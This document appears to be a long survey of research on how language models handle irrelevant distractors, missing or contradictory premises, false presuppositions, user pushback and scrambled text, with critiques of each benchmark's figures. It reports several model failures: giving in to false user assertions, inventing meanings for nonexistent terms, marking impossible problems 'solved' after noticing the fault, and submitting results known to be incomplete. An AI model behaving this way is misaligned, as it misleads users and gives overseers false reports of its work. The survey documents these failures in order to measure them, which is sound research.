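An irrelevant detail about the objects in a problem is harder to dismiss than a fact about cats. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) tested such details with the GSM-NoOp ("no operation") benchmark. The researchers, most of them at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each, then added a statement that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

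In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

The table compares accuracy on the template problems with and without the added statements. All the models date from 2024.

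| Model | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7% | 54.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |

The paper's headline drop of "up to 65%" is Phi-3-mini's, measured in percentage points from its score of 83.7% on the original GSM8K test. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the results as a sign that models match patterns from their training data rather than reason. In their view, a model that has often seen a number followed by a subtraction will subtract without understanding the sentence.

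Some of the published failures support this better than others. In one problem, Liam buys school supplies at the prices they "now cost", with an added clause that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview reduced every price by 10% and answered $261.90, which is clearly wrong because the question is what Liam should pay now.

Another problem asks how much more ten loaves at $9 each cost than ten muffins at $3 each "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The expected answer is $60, because donating food doesn't change what it cost. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. "If" normally introduces a condition that matters, so a student who gave the same answer could fairly complain about the wording.

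Ambiguity about how to treat the extra detail does not fully explain the errors of Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-medium. Mirzadeh and colleagues showed how to treat it by putting eight solved GSM-NoOp problems in the prompt, each with a solution that correctly ignored the added statement. With these examples, Llama 3 8B's accuracy hardly changed, from 18.6% to 19.2%, and Phi-3-medium's fell from 29.4% to 22.6%.

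When shown eight solved versions of the same problem without the added statement, Mistral-7B improved from 16.2% to 62.5% and Gemma 2B from 4.7% to 48.3%, possibly because these two models copied the worked method with new numbers. Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-medium again hardly improved.

### The re-test of 2026

A re-test in March 2026 examined the ambiguity more directly, using Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was current when the Apple paper came out. Apple had published its templates but not the GSM-NoOp problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new distractors based on the paper's examples. After the researchers removed malformed ones, 945 problems remained.

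With all 945 distractors, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then labelled each distractor as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant, and classed only 117 (12.4%) as truly irrelevant. With those 117, accuracy fell by at most two points for any model, which could be due to chance.

The same version of GPT-4o that did badly in 2024 coped with the selected distractors, so the difference must come from the choice of problems rather than progress between model generations. The new distractors may also differ from Apple's in other ways, but the similar drop on the full set suggests that the two sets are comparable.

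With only 117 problems, the margin of error for a model that gets about 95% right is roughly 4 points either way, so the result rules out a loss of 30 points but not one of 3 or 4. Claude Opus also labelled the distractors and kept about 36% of them, or some 340 problems. The drop was still indistinguishable from zero on this larger set, which makes the finding considerably stronger.

The labels are the weakest part of the re-test. The two auditors agreed only modestly (kappa = 0.32), and some of GPT-5.5's decisions are hard to defend. It accepted the statement that Luis took three unpaid days off in February in a problem about a later month. But it rejected "though last month they were on sale for €12 each" and a remark about how much the same bags held last season. All three describe an earlier time that the question doesn't ask about, and most careful readers would ignore them.

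Using a model as the filter is also risky because language models learn from similar text and may misread the same sentences. If GPT-5.5 labels distractors ambiguous because it wrongly treats their numbers as relevant, the filter removes the problems most likely to mislead other models, even if those problems would not confuse a person. The remaining problems will then be easy for models.

Other distractors were rightly rejected. One stated that officials later reviewed three of a basketball player's baskets and found they were worth two points instead of three, which plausibly changes the total. So the re-test shows that the large drops depend on problems with debatable wording, and that these models usually ignore plainly irrelevant details. It doesn't show that their answers to the other 828 problems were reasonable. Researchers would have to give the same problems to people who don't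 know what the test is for to find that out.

### Problems whose structure fixes the answer

Another way to avoid arguments about ambiguity is to build the problem so that the distractor can't affect the answer. Yang, Huang and colleagues did this with a benchmark called GSM-DC in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025). They draw each problem as a graph whose points are quantities and whose arrows show which quantities determine others. They first mark the path that leads to the answer, then add quantities off the path, and finally turn the graph into sentences.

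In one problem, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, the Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and the Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. The Science Park therefore has 4 Zion Markets, and the Arts Campus has 4 × 4 = 16 Meat Markets. To keep the numbers small, the benchmark does its arithmetic in remainders after division by 5, so it records the answer as 1. A distractor gives the number of T&T Supermarkets on the Engineering Campus, which isn't needed to solve the problem.

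Yang and colleagues tested six models with up to 15 distractors per problem, using 100 problems for each setting. In problems with five reasoning steps, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. These scores are low partly because a solution counts only if every step is correct and uses only quantities the model has already worked out. Final-answer accuracy was higher, but it also fell as distractors increased.

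The researchers report that distractors do more harm in problems with more steps. They describe the error rate E as a power of the number of distractors m:

E ∝ mᵟ

For Grok-3-Beta, the exponent δ rises from about 0.11 with two steps to 0.49 with five. The five-step exponent can't describe the step accuracies above. The error rate rose from 57% with one distractor to 81% with fifteen, a factor of 1.4, whereas δ = 0.49 would give a factor of 15^0.49, or about 3.8.

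GSM-DC shows that distractors can do harm even without ambiguity, but it doesn't separate irrelevance from length, since fifteen distractors also make a problem much longer. The sentences are also repetitive and unnatural, and people might lose track of the supermarkets too.

In *†DAGGER*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026) used more natural problems, written in Bangla. They added three kinds of distractor: a number that belongs to a different person or place, an irrelevant property of the same object, and an event that never happened or was later reversed. GPT-4.1 and a native speaker with mathematical training checked that the distractors hadn't changed the answers. Of a possible 3,750 problems, 3,685 (98%) passed.

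The distractors still lowered accuracy considerably. On a Bangla version of some GSM8K problems, accuracy fell from 76.8% to 54.3% for Gemma 3 12B and from 88.0% to 70.5% for Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model. Qwen3-8B's average answer also grew from 2,074 to 3,662 tokens. The largest drop was 40.7 points, for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on another problem set. Numbers about a different person or place caused the most errors.

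These results are compatible with the re-test. The native speaker checked whether the correct answer stayed the same, while GPT-5.5 judged whether a solver might reasonably use the detail, a much stricter standard. The models are also small (3 to 12 billion parameters), and Bangla is less common in training data than English.

Larger commercial models may cope better. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (*GSM-Noise*, July 2026) tested models on school arithmetic problems altered to resemble real users' untidy questions. The noise impaired open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen more than closed models.

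### Misleading documents

Many products now give a model search results, earlier messages or the output of other software along with the question. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested how much irrelevant material of this kind affects models' performance. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, combines 11 datasets covering question answering from retrieved documents, reasoning, alignment (including a test of social bias) and tool use. It contains 2,766 questions, each with a clean version and three noisy ones.

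One noisy version adds random documents, another adds unrelated chat conversations, and the third adds a hard negative, a document that resembles useful material but doesn't help answer the question. The datasets for retrieved documents already included hard negatives, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new ones for the reasoning and alignment questions.

A hard negative is a much harder test than a stray sentence. The fact about cats shares nothing with an algebra problem, so a reader can dismiss it by its topic, but a hard negative may mention the same people, events or scientific concepts as the question. The model has to use the content to determine that it doesn't support an answer, even though there is some reason to expect a supplied document to be useful. Jia and Liang's sentence about the wrong "Champ Bowl" was a short version of a hard negative.

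The table shows how much each model's average score fell relative to the clean version. The first three columns contain the published figures, which use a harmonic mean. The last column uses the arithmetic mean, calculated from the published scores for each dataset.

| Model | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives | Hard negatives, ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.0% | 19.6% | 38.3% | 29% |
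| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6% | 19.3% | 35.4% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 25.3% | 17.9% | 34.2% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15.1% | 23.8% | 30.3% | 21% |
| Qwen3-30B | 15.2% | 16.1% | 40.5% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6% | 20.4% | 43.9% | 36% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 64.2% | 29.2% | 80.6% | 45% |

Lee and colleagues describe a drop of up to 80% in "state-of-the-art models", but that figure belongs to the weakest model in the table. It also owes a lot to the harmonic mean, which for n scores is:

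n ÷ (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + ... + 1/xₙ)

A score close to zero has a very large reciprocal, which pulls the harmonic mean down. R1-Distill-Llama-8B's score on a set of customer service tasks for a shop fell from 10.2% to 0.8%. Leaving out that dataset reduces the drop in the harmonic mean from 80.6% to 51%.

The scores for individual datasets also differ from ordinary accuracy. On most datasets, Lee and colleagues estimated the chance that at least one of several answers is right. For the tool tasks, they estimated the chance that all of several attempts succeed. If a model's success rate on a single attempt falls from 90% to 80%, its chance of at least one success in eight attempts stays very close to 100%, while its chance of eight successes falls from 43% to 17%. The benchmark therefore tends to understate the harm on most tasks and exaggerate it on the tool tasks.

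Even so, the ordinary averages show losses of 21% to 45%. A misleading document matters most when the answer has to come from documents. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 87.3% to 37.4% on Musique, which requires combining facts from several documents, but only from 87.7% to 83.2% on AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems. There are exceptions, such as DeepSeek-R1-0528, which fell from 76.0% to 41.4% on AIME25.

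Weak quality control may account for some of the losses. Lee and colleagues used a model to check that a hard negative neither changes nor reveals the answer, and the check removed only 2.7% of the questions. When researchers checked CatAttack's successful rewrites by hand, they rejected 40%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because CatAttack selected rewrites that had already caused errors, but the automatic check probably missed some faulty documents.

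Lee and colleagues also conclude that random text is enough to cause misaligned behaviour, but the two results they cite from the test of social bias come from hard negatives. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 94.0% to 60.5%, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 fell from 93.0% to 33.7%. With random documents, they scored 90.0% and 87.0% respectively. Random chats did have a large effect on another alignment test, which asks about a model's wish to survive. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on that test fell from 84.4% to 53.7%.

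The researchers also let models plan in several steps and use tools such as a calculator or document search. This improved scores on clean questions but lowered them on all three noisy versions. Lee and colleagues think a wrong idea from a distractor can influence later steps and lead to further searches, which bring in more irrelevant material.

### Similarity, uncertainty and attention

To see which distractors do the most harm, Lee and colleagues measured how similar each one was to its question and sorted the pairs into five groups by similarity. Accuracy fell and reasoning grew longer as similarity increased. Longer distractors didn't lead to longer answers, so the extra reasoning probably came from the distractors' content rather than their length. However, the most similar groups presumably contain most of the hard negatives, so the trend may partly reflect other differences between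 hard negatives and random text.

The researchers also found that models became less certain as the number of hard negatives rose from zero to ten. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability and higher when several tokens are plausible. For each answer, they averaged the entropy of the ten tokens where it was highest. This measures uncertainty about the next token, which can occur in correct answers as well as wrong ones.

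Finally, they looked at attention, the part of a model that determines how strongly each position draws on earlier ones. They gave Qwen3-4B simple arithmetic questions with distracting details. In one question, the user has a cat and a dog, and there is a 46% probability that the animals have particular weights. The model placed strong attention on the distractor tokens far more often when it answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly.

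This is consistent with the model using the irrelevant numbers, but it doesn't show that the attention caused the errors. A model might return to the distractor because it is already failing to solve the problem, as R1 did with the number 175. A better test would be to change the attention and see whether the answer changes. The result also comes from one small model and one type of question.

### Comparison with people

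None of these studies seems to have tested a group of people on its altered questions and reported their scores. Rajeev and colleagues state that people ignore the CatAttack triggers, but when they solved the rewritten problems themselves, they knew which text was irrelevant. The native speaker who checked the Bangla problems was verifying answers rather than taking the test. Yang and colleagues cite a 1974 psychology experiment, the Flanker task, in which distractors made people slower and less accurate, but that task doesn't involve word problems.

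The closest human comparison is still Jia and Liang's 2017 test, in which people's scores fell by 3.4 points after the researchers added one randomly chosen misleading sentence to a paragraph. A model that loses a few points on GSM-NoOp or NoisyBench might therefore do no worse than people, but a 30-point loss on a problem about kiwis is probably worse.

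## Experiments with contradictory, missing and false statements

Unlike a typo or an irrelevant sentence, a missing number or one that conflicts with the others changes what a correct answer would be. The right response is usually to point out the fault, ask for the missing information or decline to answer. A model that gives a confident number has failed such a test even if its arithmetic is perfect. (Adding a "not" is different again, because the new question still has an ordinary answer. The Robust Reasoning Benchmark, a stress test covered in the next section, includes items with double negation and antonyms.)

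The table shows four versions of one recipe problem. The contradictory version is based on a problem from *DNR Bench* (Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), and the other three are adapted from that problem.

| Version | Problem | Proper response |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | A recipe needs 200 mL of milk. The batter takes 60%, and the frosting and glaze share the rest equally. How much goes into the glaze? | 40 mL |
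| Premise missing | The same, but the batter takes "some" of the milk | Ask how much the batter takes |
| Premises contradictory | The sound version, plus "but the frosting uses 70 mL" | Point out that an equal share would be 40 mL, not 70 |
| False presupposition | The sound version, but ending "Why does the glaze need more milk than the batter?" | Say that it needs less (40 mL, against 120 mL for the batter) |

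The right reply is open to some debate, as with the ambiguous distractors in GSM-NoOp. A helpful reply to the contradictory version might add that the glaze gets 10 mL if the 70 mL is right and the shares are unequal. Several results below depend on whether the researchers accept a reply that mentions the fault and then answers anyway.

### Missing premises

In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) define a question as missing a premise if it had exactly one answer before the premise was removed and no longer does. They removed a number from each of 582 GSM8K problems and a condition from each of 58 competition problems. GPT-4o then judged whether each reply identified the gap and either declined to answer or asked for the missing information.

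| Model | Tokens, sound GSM8K | Tokens, premise missing | Declined or asked, GSM8K | Declined or asked, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% | 15.4% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% | 30.8% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% | 3.8% |
| s1.1-32B | 1,896 | 5,024 | 16.0% | 15.4% |

The last four are reasoning models, and their replies became two to four times longer when a premise was missing, while the other two models' replies became slightly shorter. Fan and colleagues conclude that models without special training in reasoning handle missing premises better. The difference in length clearly supports this, but the content of the replies supports it less clearly, since o1 declined to answer or asked for more information more often than any other model in the table. All the models did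 worse on the competition problems, where noticing that something is missing takes real mathematics.

The fault was much more obvious when the researchers attached the question from one simple problem to the text of another. GPT-4o detected 96% of these mismatches and DeepSeek-R1 detected 84%. DeepSeek-R1 did much worse on formulas with undefined variables, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?", which it declined to answer only 6% of the time. Leaving such a formula unchanged is arguably correct, but DeepSeek-R1 also generated thousands of tokens in response to "What is the value of a?" before answering 2.

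Fan and colleagues also looked for doubts in the chains of thought. On the GSM8K problems, 95.5% of DeepSeek-R1's replies contained doubts about whether the question was solvable, on average at about the second step. This suggests that the model usually detected the missing information. However, the figures cover only faulty questions, and reasoning models often generate doubts about sound ones too.

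Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, tested whether reasoning models ask for missing information. Their benchmark, CRITIC-math, has 1,311 incomplete problems. Some lack a premise, and others lack a question, as in "A bicycle is traveling at 20 feet per minute." Five models, including DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 with thinking on, asked for information in about 25% of cases when given only the problem. This rose to about 50% when the prompt told them to ask if necessary.

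Even when invited to ask questions, the models asked about fewer than 9% of the sound problems. The share of all problems they handled correctly, by asking about incomplete ones but not sound ones, rose from about 40% to 65% with the invitation.

Models also reasoned much less when they asked. On one of the two problem sets, DeepSeek-R1 with the invitation used 0.6 times its normal amount of thinking when it asked about a missing premise, and 2.1 times when it didn't. Part of this difference may arise because obvious gaps are quicker to find and more likely to prompt a question.

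When the question was missing, models usually made one up. This is a milder failure than inventing a premise, since a guess at what the user wants may be useful, but asking the user would be better.

Huang and colleagues found much less explicit recognition of missing premises than Fan and colleagues did. When DeepSeek-R1 failed on problems with missing premises without the invitation, it recognised a need to ask in only 24% of its chains of thought. But their standard was stricter than counting any doubt about whether a problem could be solved, and they checked only the first ten steps of long chains. In about 77% of the chains, the model tried to deal with the gap, for instance by assuming a value.

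### Answers up to 70 times longer

The DNR ("Don't Reason") benchmark has 150 prompts, including ones that refer to documents that don't exist, ask for impossible arithmetic or don't give enough information to answer. Bamgbose and colleagues report that reasoning models used up to 70 times as many tokens as the baseline, GPT-4o. When given instructions on how to handle such prompts, the models used 2 to 20 times as many.

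On the contradictory milk problem, one of the worst cases, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B identified the conflict early but still wrote more than 29,000 tokens. With an instruction in the prompt to avoid such traps, it answered correctly within 2,760 tokens.

The factor of 70 isn't typical of ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the first prompts by hand, tried them on several models to find failures, and used them as templates for the rest. The length of GPT-4o's replies is also a questionable measure of how many tokens are necessary, because its short replies were often wrong. The table shows accuracy on two of the five categories, without and with the instructions.

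| Model | Impossible arithmetic | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16% → 68% | 42% → 98% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 0% → 4% | 12% → 82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% → 76% | 0% → 20% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 0% → 0% | 0% → 2% |

These scores, including the zeros, count only replies within 1,000 tokens, so a model that reached the right conclusion later got no credit. With the instructions and no length limit, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did better than GPT-4o on average across all five categories, so the low scores mostly reflect slowness.

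The researchers' colleagues also made mistakes, averaging 82% accuracy on 25 of the prompts and doing worst on the arithmetic.

The instructions lowered accuracy in another category, in which a long story precedes a simple question such as how things are going. GPT-4o fell from 84% to 8% and Claude from 80% to 4%. The instructions covered unanswerable and missing questions, but the models applied them so broadly that they didn't answer the real question at the end. This category tests what happens when a general instruction conflicts with the user's request. It has only 25 prompts, but the drops are far too large to be chance.

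### Things that do not exist

A question can also have an unstated false premise. For example, "When did the Delta Air train crash happen?" implies that there was such a crash. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up 62,411 names like this by recombining parts of real terms and titles, and kept only those that never appear in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They asked 23 models either whether the thing exists or about one of its details. A reply counted as an invention if it described the thing as real without expressing enough doubt.

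The table gives the share of inventions for about 1,060 made-up scientific, medical and legal terms.

| Model | "Does it exist?" | "What does it mean?" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.4% | 67.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 4.1% | 54.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 2.4% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 40.5% |
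| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.9% | 9.1% |

Every model invented more meanings when the question was worded as if the term existed. Larger models weren't reliably better. Llama 3.3 70B invented meanings for 51% of the terms, nearly twice as many as Llama 3.1 8B in the table. The low invention rates of Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B are less impressive than they look, because both models were also relatively likely to decline questions about real things.

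The reasoning models in the study generally invented more than the others, but more reasoning effort didn't simply mean more invention. GPT-OSS-20B did better at medium effort than at low effort. The comparison leaves out unfinished replies, however, and at medium effort only 80% of the replies about meaning were complete. Even if all the unfinished ones had ended in an invention, the total would have been:

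0.805 × 41.0% + 19.5% = 52.5%

That is still slightly below the 54.8% at low effort. For most of the other questions, too many replies are missing to say which setting was better. At high effort the model hardly ever finished.

Few people ask about made-up terms on purpose, but the models' tendency to decline them correlated with their tendency to decline rare real terms (a correlation coefficient of 0.78), so the results are relevant to doctors and lawyers who ask about unusual terms. Jung and Gonen say that a web search often solves the problem for made-up terms, though it may help less with rare ones.

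Accuracy can also fall as a question presupposes a false claim more strongly. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) reports accuracy on false claims at five levels of presupposition. From the weakest level to the strongest, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 74.7% to 36.5% with thinking off, and from 80.0% to 55.2% with thinking on. GPT-OSS-20B's fell from 72.7% to 15.5% with reasoning off, and from 78.8% to 29.6% at medium reasoning effort. Reasoning helped both models at every level, and more at the strongest level than at the weakest.

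This seems to conflict with *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline. It found that training a model to reason made it worse at declining, by 24% on average. Both results can be true, because switching thinking off doesn't undo the training. The training may make a model more inclined to answer, while thinking before a particular reply still helps it to find the fault.

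### Contradictions

Finding a contradiction often takes several steps, and reasoning models are clearly better at it. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models 380 sets of contradictory statements about the locations of fictional places and asked them either to infer how two places relate or to point out the inconsistency. GPT-4o noticed the contradiction in 15% of the sets and DeepSeek-V3 in 38%, while the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1, o1-mini and o4-mini noticed it in 58%, 91% and 99%. The prompt explicitly allowed models to point out an inconsistency, so reluctance to object probably doesn't explain GPT-4o's low score.

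Problems that make no sense as a whole are harder to classify. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) reports that five models declined about a third of the nonsensical problems. OpenAI's o3 gave an ordinary solution to 29% of the nonsensical problems, although it gave acceptable answers to all the problems from mathematics education.

The strongest test of recent models is Yang and Wang's (2026) *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, which uses 30 pairs of problems. In each pair, one changed value or assumption makes the second version physically impossible. In one pair, a beam rests on ground that can push it up but can't hold it down. Calculation shows that the beam's left end lifts by 3.49 mm, but the impossible version gives a gauge reading of 2.84 mm downwards. Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and the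 prompt didn't warn that a problem might be faulty.

Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems. Opus 5 rejected 23, Opus 4.8 rejected 7, Sonnet 5 rejected 3 and Haiku 4.5 rejected 2. Skill at solving sound problems doesn't explain the differences, because GPT-5.5 solved fewer of them than Opus 4.8 (16 of 25, compared with 19) but rejected 28 of the impossible ones.

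Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together missed 12 impossible problems, although all 12 replies stated the fault. In 11 of them, the model then answered a corrected version and still reported the original as "solved". On a problem about a beam, for example, Fable 5.1 wrote that the gauge reading was inconsistent with the rest of the problem, then ignored the reading and solved what was left.

An engineer who read that reply would probably find it useful, but a program that reads only the status would treat the impossible problem as solved. The result is therefore more worrying for automated systems than for conversation. Sonnet 5 made a more serious mistake. In 14 of the 30 problems, it ran a check that should have revealed the fault but drew the wrong conclusion from it. In the beam problem, it took the faulty reading as confirmation that the end had stayed down.

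### False statements and users who disagree

In *Thinking in a Crowd*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) added short background notes to 6,828 science questions. Some notes contradicted the textbook, such as one that defined "paradox" as exaggeration. With thinking on, one false note lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 96.2% to 79.9% or 77.3%, depending on the note. With thinking off, accuracy fell from 86.4% to 76.2% or 74.3%.

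False notes lowered accuracy more with thinking on, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that thinking amplifies the damage. But the model had more correct answers to lose with thinking on, and it was still more accurate than with thinking off, even after reading a false note. Thinking lowered accuracy only for Hunyuan-7B with two false notes, from 63.6% to 62.5%. These models may also have treated the notes as definitions to use for the question, which would be sensible when a user supplies background information.

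Users can also dispute a model's answer. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking "Are you sure?" made models change 4% to 11% of their answers. When the user asserted something false, they changed 15% to 34% of them, and in 13% to 27.5% of cases the answer went from right to wrong. The figure for o3 was 18%.

Smaller models can be much less stable. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a Qwen and a Llama model gave up correct answers 41.8% and 43.1% of the time under various kinds of pressure. When their first answer was wrong, the same pressure led them to the right one in only 12.5% and 14.0% of cases. Some of this difference is expected, since a model is more likely to be wrong about things it doesn't know. "Are you sure?" was among the most effective challenges for Qwen, while Llama changed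 its answer more often in response to emotional appeals. A test with a single follow-up message could therefore make either model look more stable, depending on the message.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) points out that a flip rate, which measures only how often answers change, doesn't distinguish between a model correcting a mistake and giving in to a user's objection. The paper scores changes against the right answer and repeats each conversation without the objection to see how often the model would have changed its answer anyway.

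Even with such controls, a changed answer needn't be a response to social pressure. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) compared a wrong answer attributed to a named speaker with similar text attributed to nobody. The unattributed text swayed models 91.6% of the time, and the named speaker 51.3%. Six repetitions swayed them 74.7% of the time, and six different speakers 62.7%. Much apparent deference may therefore come from the wrong answer being in the text. When models switched to a wrong answer, its probability rose by 0.79 on average, from 0.06, so a high probability after a switch doesn't show that the new answer is right.

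*Who Flips?* (2026) removes social pressure in another way, by showing the model a coherent argument for a wrong option with no user objecting. This would be the better test for systems in which models read each other's reasoning.

### Errors planted in a chain of thought

Models also have to continue from earlier steps, their own or another system's, that may be wrong. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models GSM8K problems, each with a partly written solution to complete. They altered the solution in five ways: a wrong arithmetic result, a change of units, a false equation attributed to the problem's author, missing steps, and extra irrelevant remarks. The table shows the drop in score, in percentage points, compared with a correct partial solution. A minus sign means the score rose.

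| Model | Arithmetic | Units | Author's claim | Missing steps | Extra remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 58 | 33 | 7 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56 | 11 | 7 | 0 | −2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 | 7 | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25 | 20 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average of all 13 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

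Arithmetic errors did the most damage, mostly to small models. In one problem, the partial solution gave 42 + 14 as 54, not 56. GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In another problem, Gemini 3 Flash called the planted error a typo, recalculated the value and got the right answer.

Changing the units lowered the largest models' scores by 1 to 8 points in Aravindan and Kejriwal's experiments. Only GPT-4o-mini and Ministral 3B lost 20 points or more. These results don't support the paper's claim that such changes lower even the largest models' scores by 20% to 30%.

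The changes of units weren't really errors either. One solution correctly gave 10 × 16 minutes as 9,600 seconds. The question asked for minutes, so GPT-4o-mini's answer of 9,600 was wrong. But some questions only ask how long something takes, and for those an answer in seconds is as good as one in minutes. Part of the measured loss may therefore come from the scoring, a problem the researchers acknowledge.

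### Failure of understanding or learned compliance

A model may answer a faulty question because it missed the fault, or because its training taught it to answer anyway. Researchers can't tell which from a wrong answer alone, so they also need to test whether the model can recognise the same fault when that is its only task.

*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested models with beams loaded beyond collapse and disks spun beyond their bursting speed. In the main test, Opus 5 rejected only 1 of 20 impossible beams, although it calculated collapse loads very precisely when asked separately. On a new set of designs, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted some impossible ones when they had to give full answers. When asked only whether the load or speed was possible, Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs and Gemini rejected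 all 20 impossible beams it was given, and neither rejected a valid design.

So these two models could judge the designs. That doesn't prove that they did so while writing the full answers, because the short question told them exactly what to check. The full answers give some direct evidence of whether models checked. In the main test, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave 74 answers that accepted an impossible design. In 27 of them, the model stated that the design broke the limit or wrote down a limit below the stated value. Another 29 fitted altered assumptions, and the other 18 showed no sign of a check.

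Even the 27 are not all simple cases of compliance. For the beams, three of the four requested quantities still have valid values beyond collapse, but the reply format allowed only one status. A model could reasonably have reported the task as solved because it could solve most of it.

The PhantomBench results fit the same pattern, since models that say a term doesn't exist will often still explain what it means. Huang and colleagues' results are stronger evidence of compliance, because inviting models to ask for missing information roughly doubled their requests on incomplete problems and caused few on complete ones. A model that couldn't detect that information was missing would have asked about both kinds equally often.

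Training on another model's replies can also make a model more compliant. After Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on only 50 of DeepSeek-R1's replies to unsolvable formulas, it gave longer answers and declined faulty questions less often.

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of five small reasoning models. By the end of the chain of thought, most classifiers could tell answerable from unanswerable problems more than 80% of the time. This shows that the information was present, but not that the models used it. When the researchers interrupted the models and asked why the problem was unanswerable, many gave a correct explanation, but this is weaker evidence because the question itself revealed that there was a fault.

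Although the prompt in the same study told the models to reply "I don't know" to unsolvable problems, they did so for only 17% to 54% of those based on competition mathematics. Given this result, GPT-4o's trouble with contradictory places and Sonnet 5's misread checks, many failures are probably failures of understanding, especially in weaker models and on harder problems.

Compliance seems to matter more in capable models, including those that carry out long tasks. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives such models tasks with missing information. It reports that Claude often recognised that it couldn't complete a task but submitted a result anyway, while GPT models more often worked confidently from a wrong belief. Both failures seem avoidable. In Yang and Wang's tests of beams and disks, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs, including some only 0.01% over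 the limit, and accepted all 70 valid ones.

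## Stress tests with scrambled and nonsensical text

People can still read the questions in the experiments above, even when they are faulty. Stress tests use text that is much harder to read. In some, researchers scramble a text that a patient person could decode and test whether a model can decode it too. In others, a search program produces strings that look like gibberish to people but make a model respond as if it had received an ordinary sentence.

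### Competition problems in disguise

The Robust Reasoning Benchmark (2026) disguises problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Every transformation is reversible. The prompt explains the rule and tells the model to recover the original problem before solving it. The paper counts 13 transformations in its abstract and 15 in its results. Most belong to one of these groups:

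| Group | What happens to the text |
|---|---|
| Reversal | The sentences, the words, or the letters within each word appear in reverse order |
| Mixing | A second problem alternates with the first by line, by word or by single character |
| Redefined terms | Some terms stand for others, with the definitions in the middle of the question |
| Grids | The text zigzags across several rows, follows the edge of a rectangle, or snakes along rows or columns |

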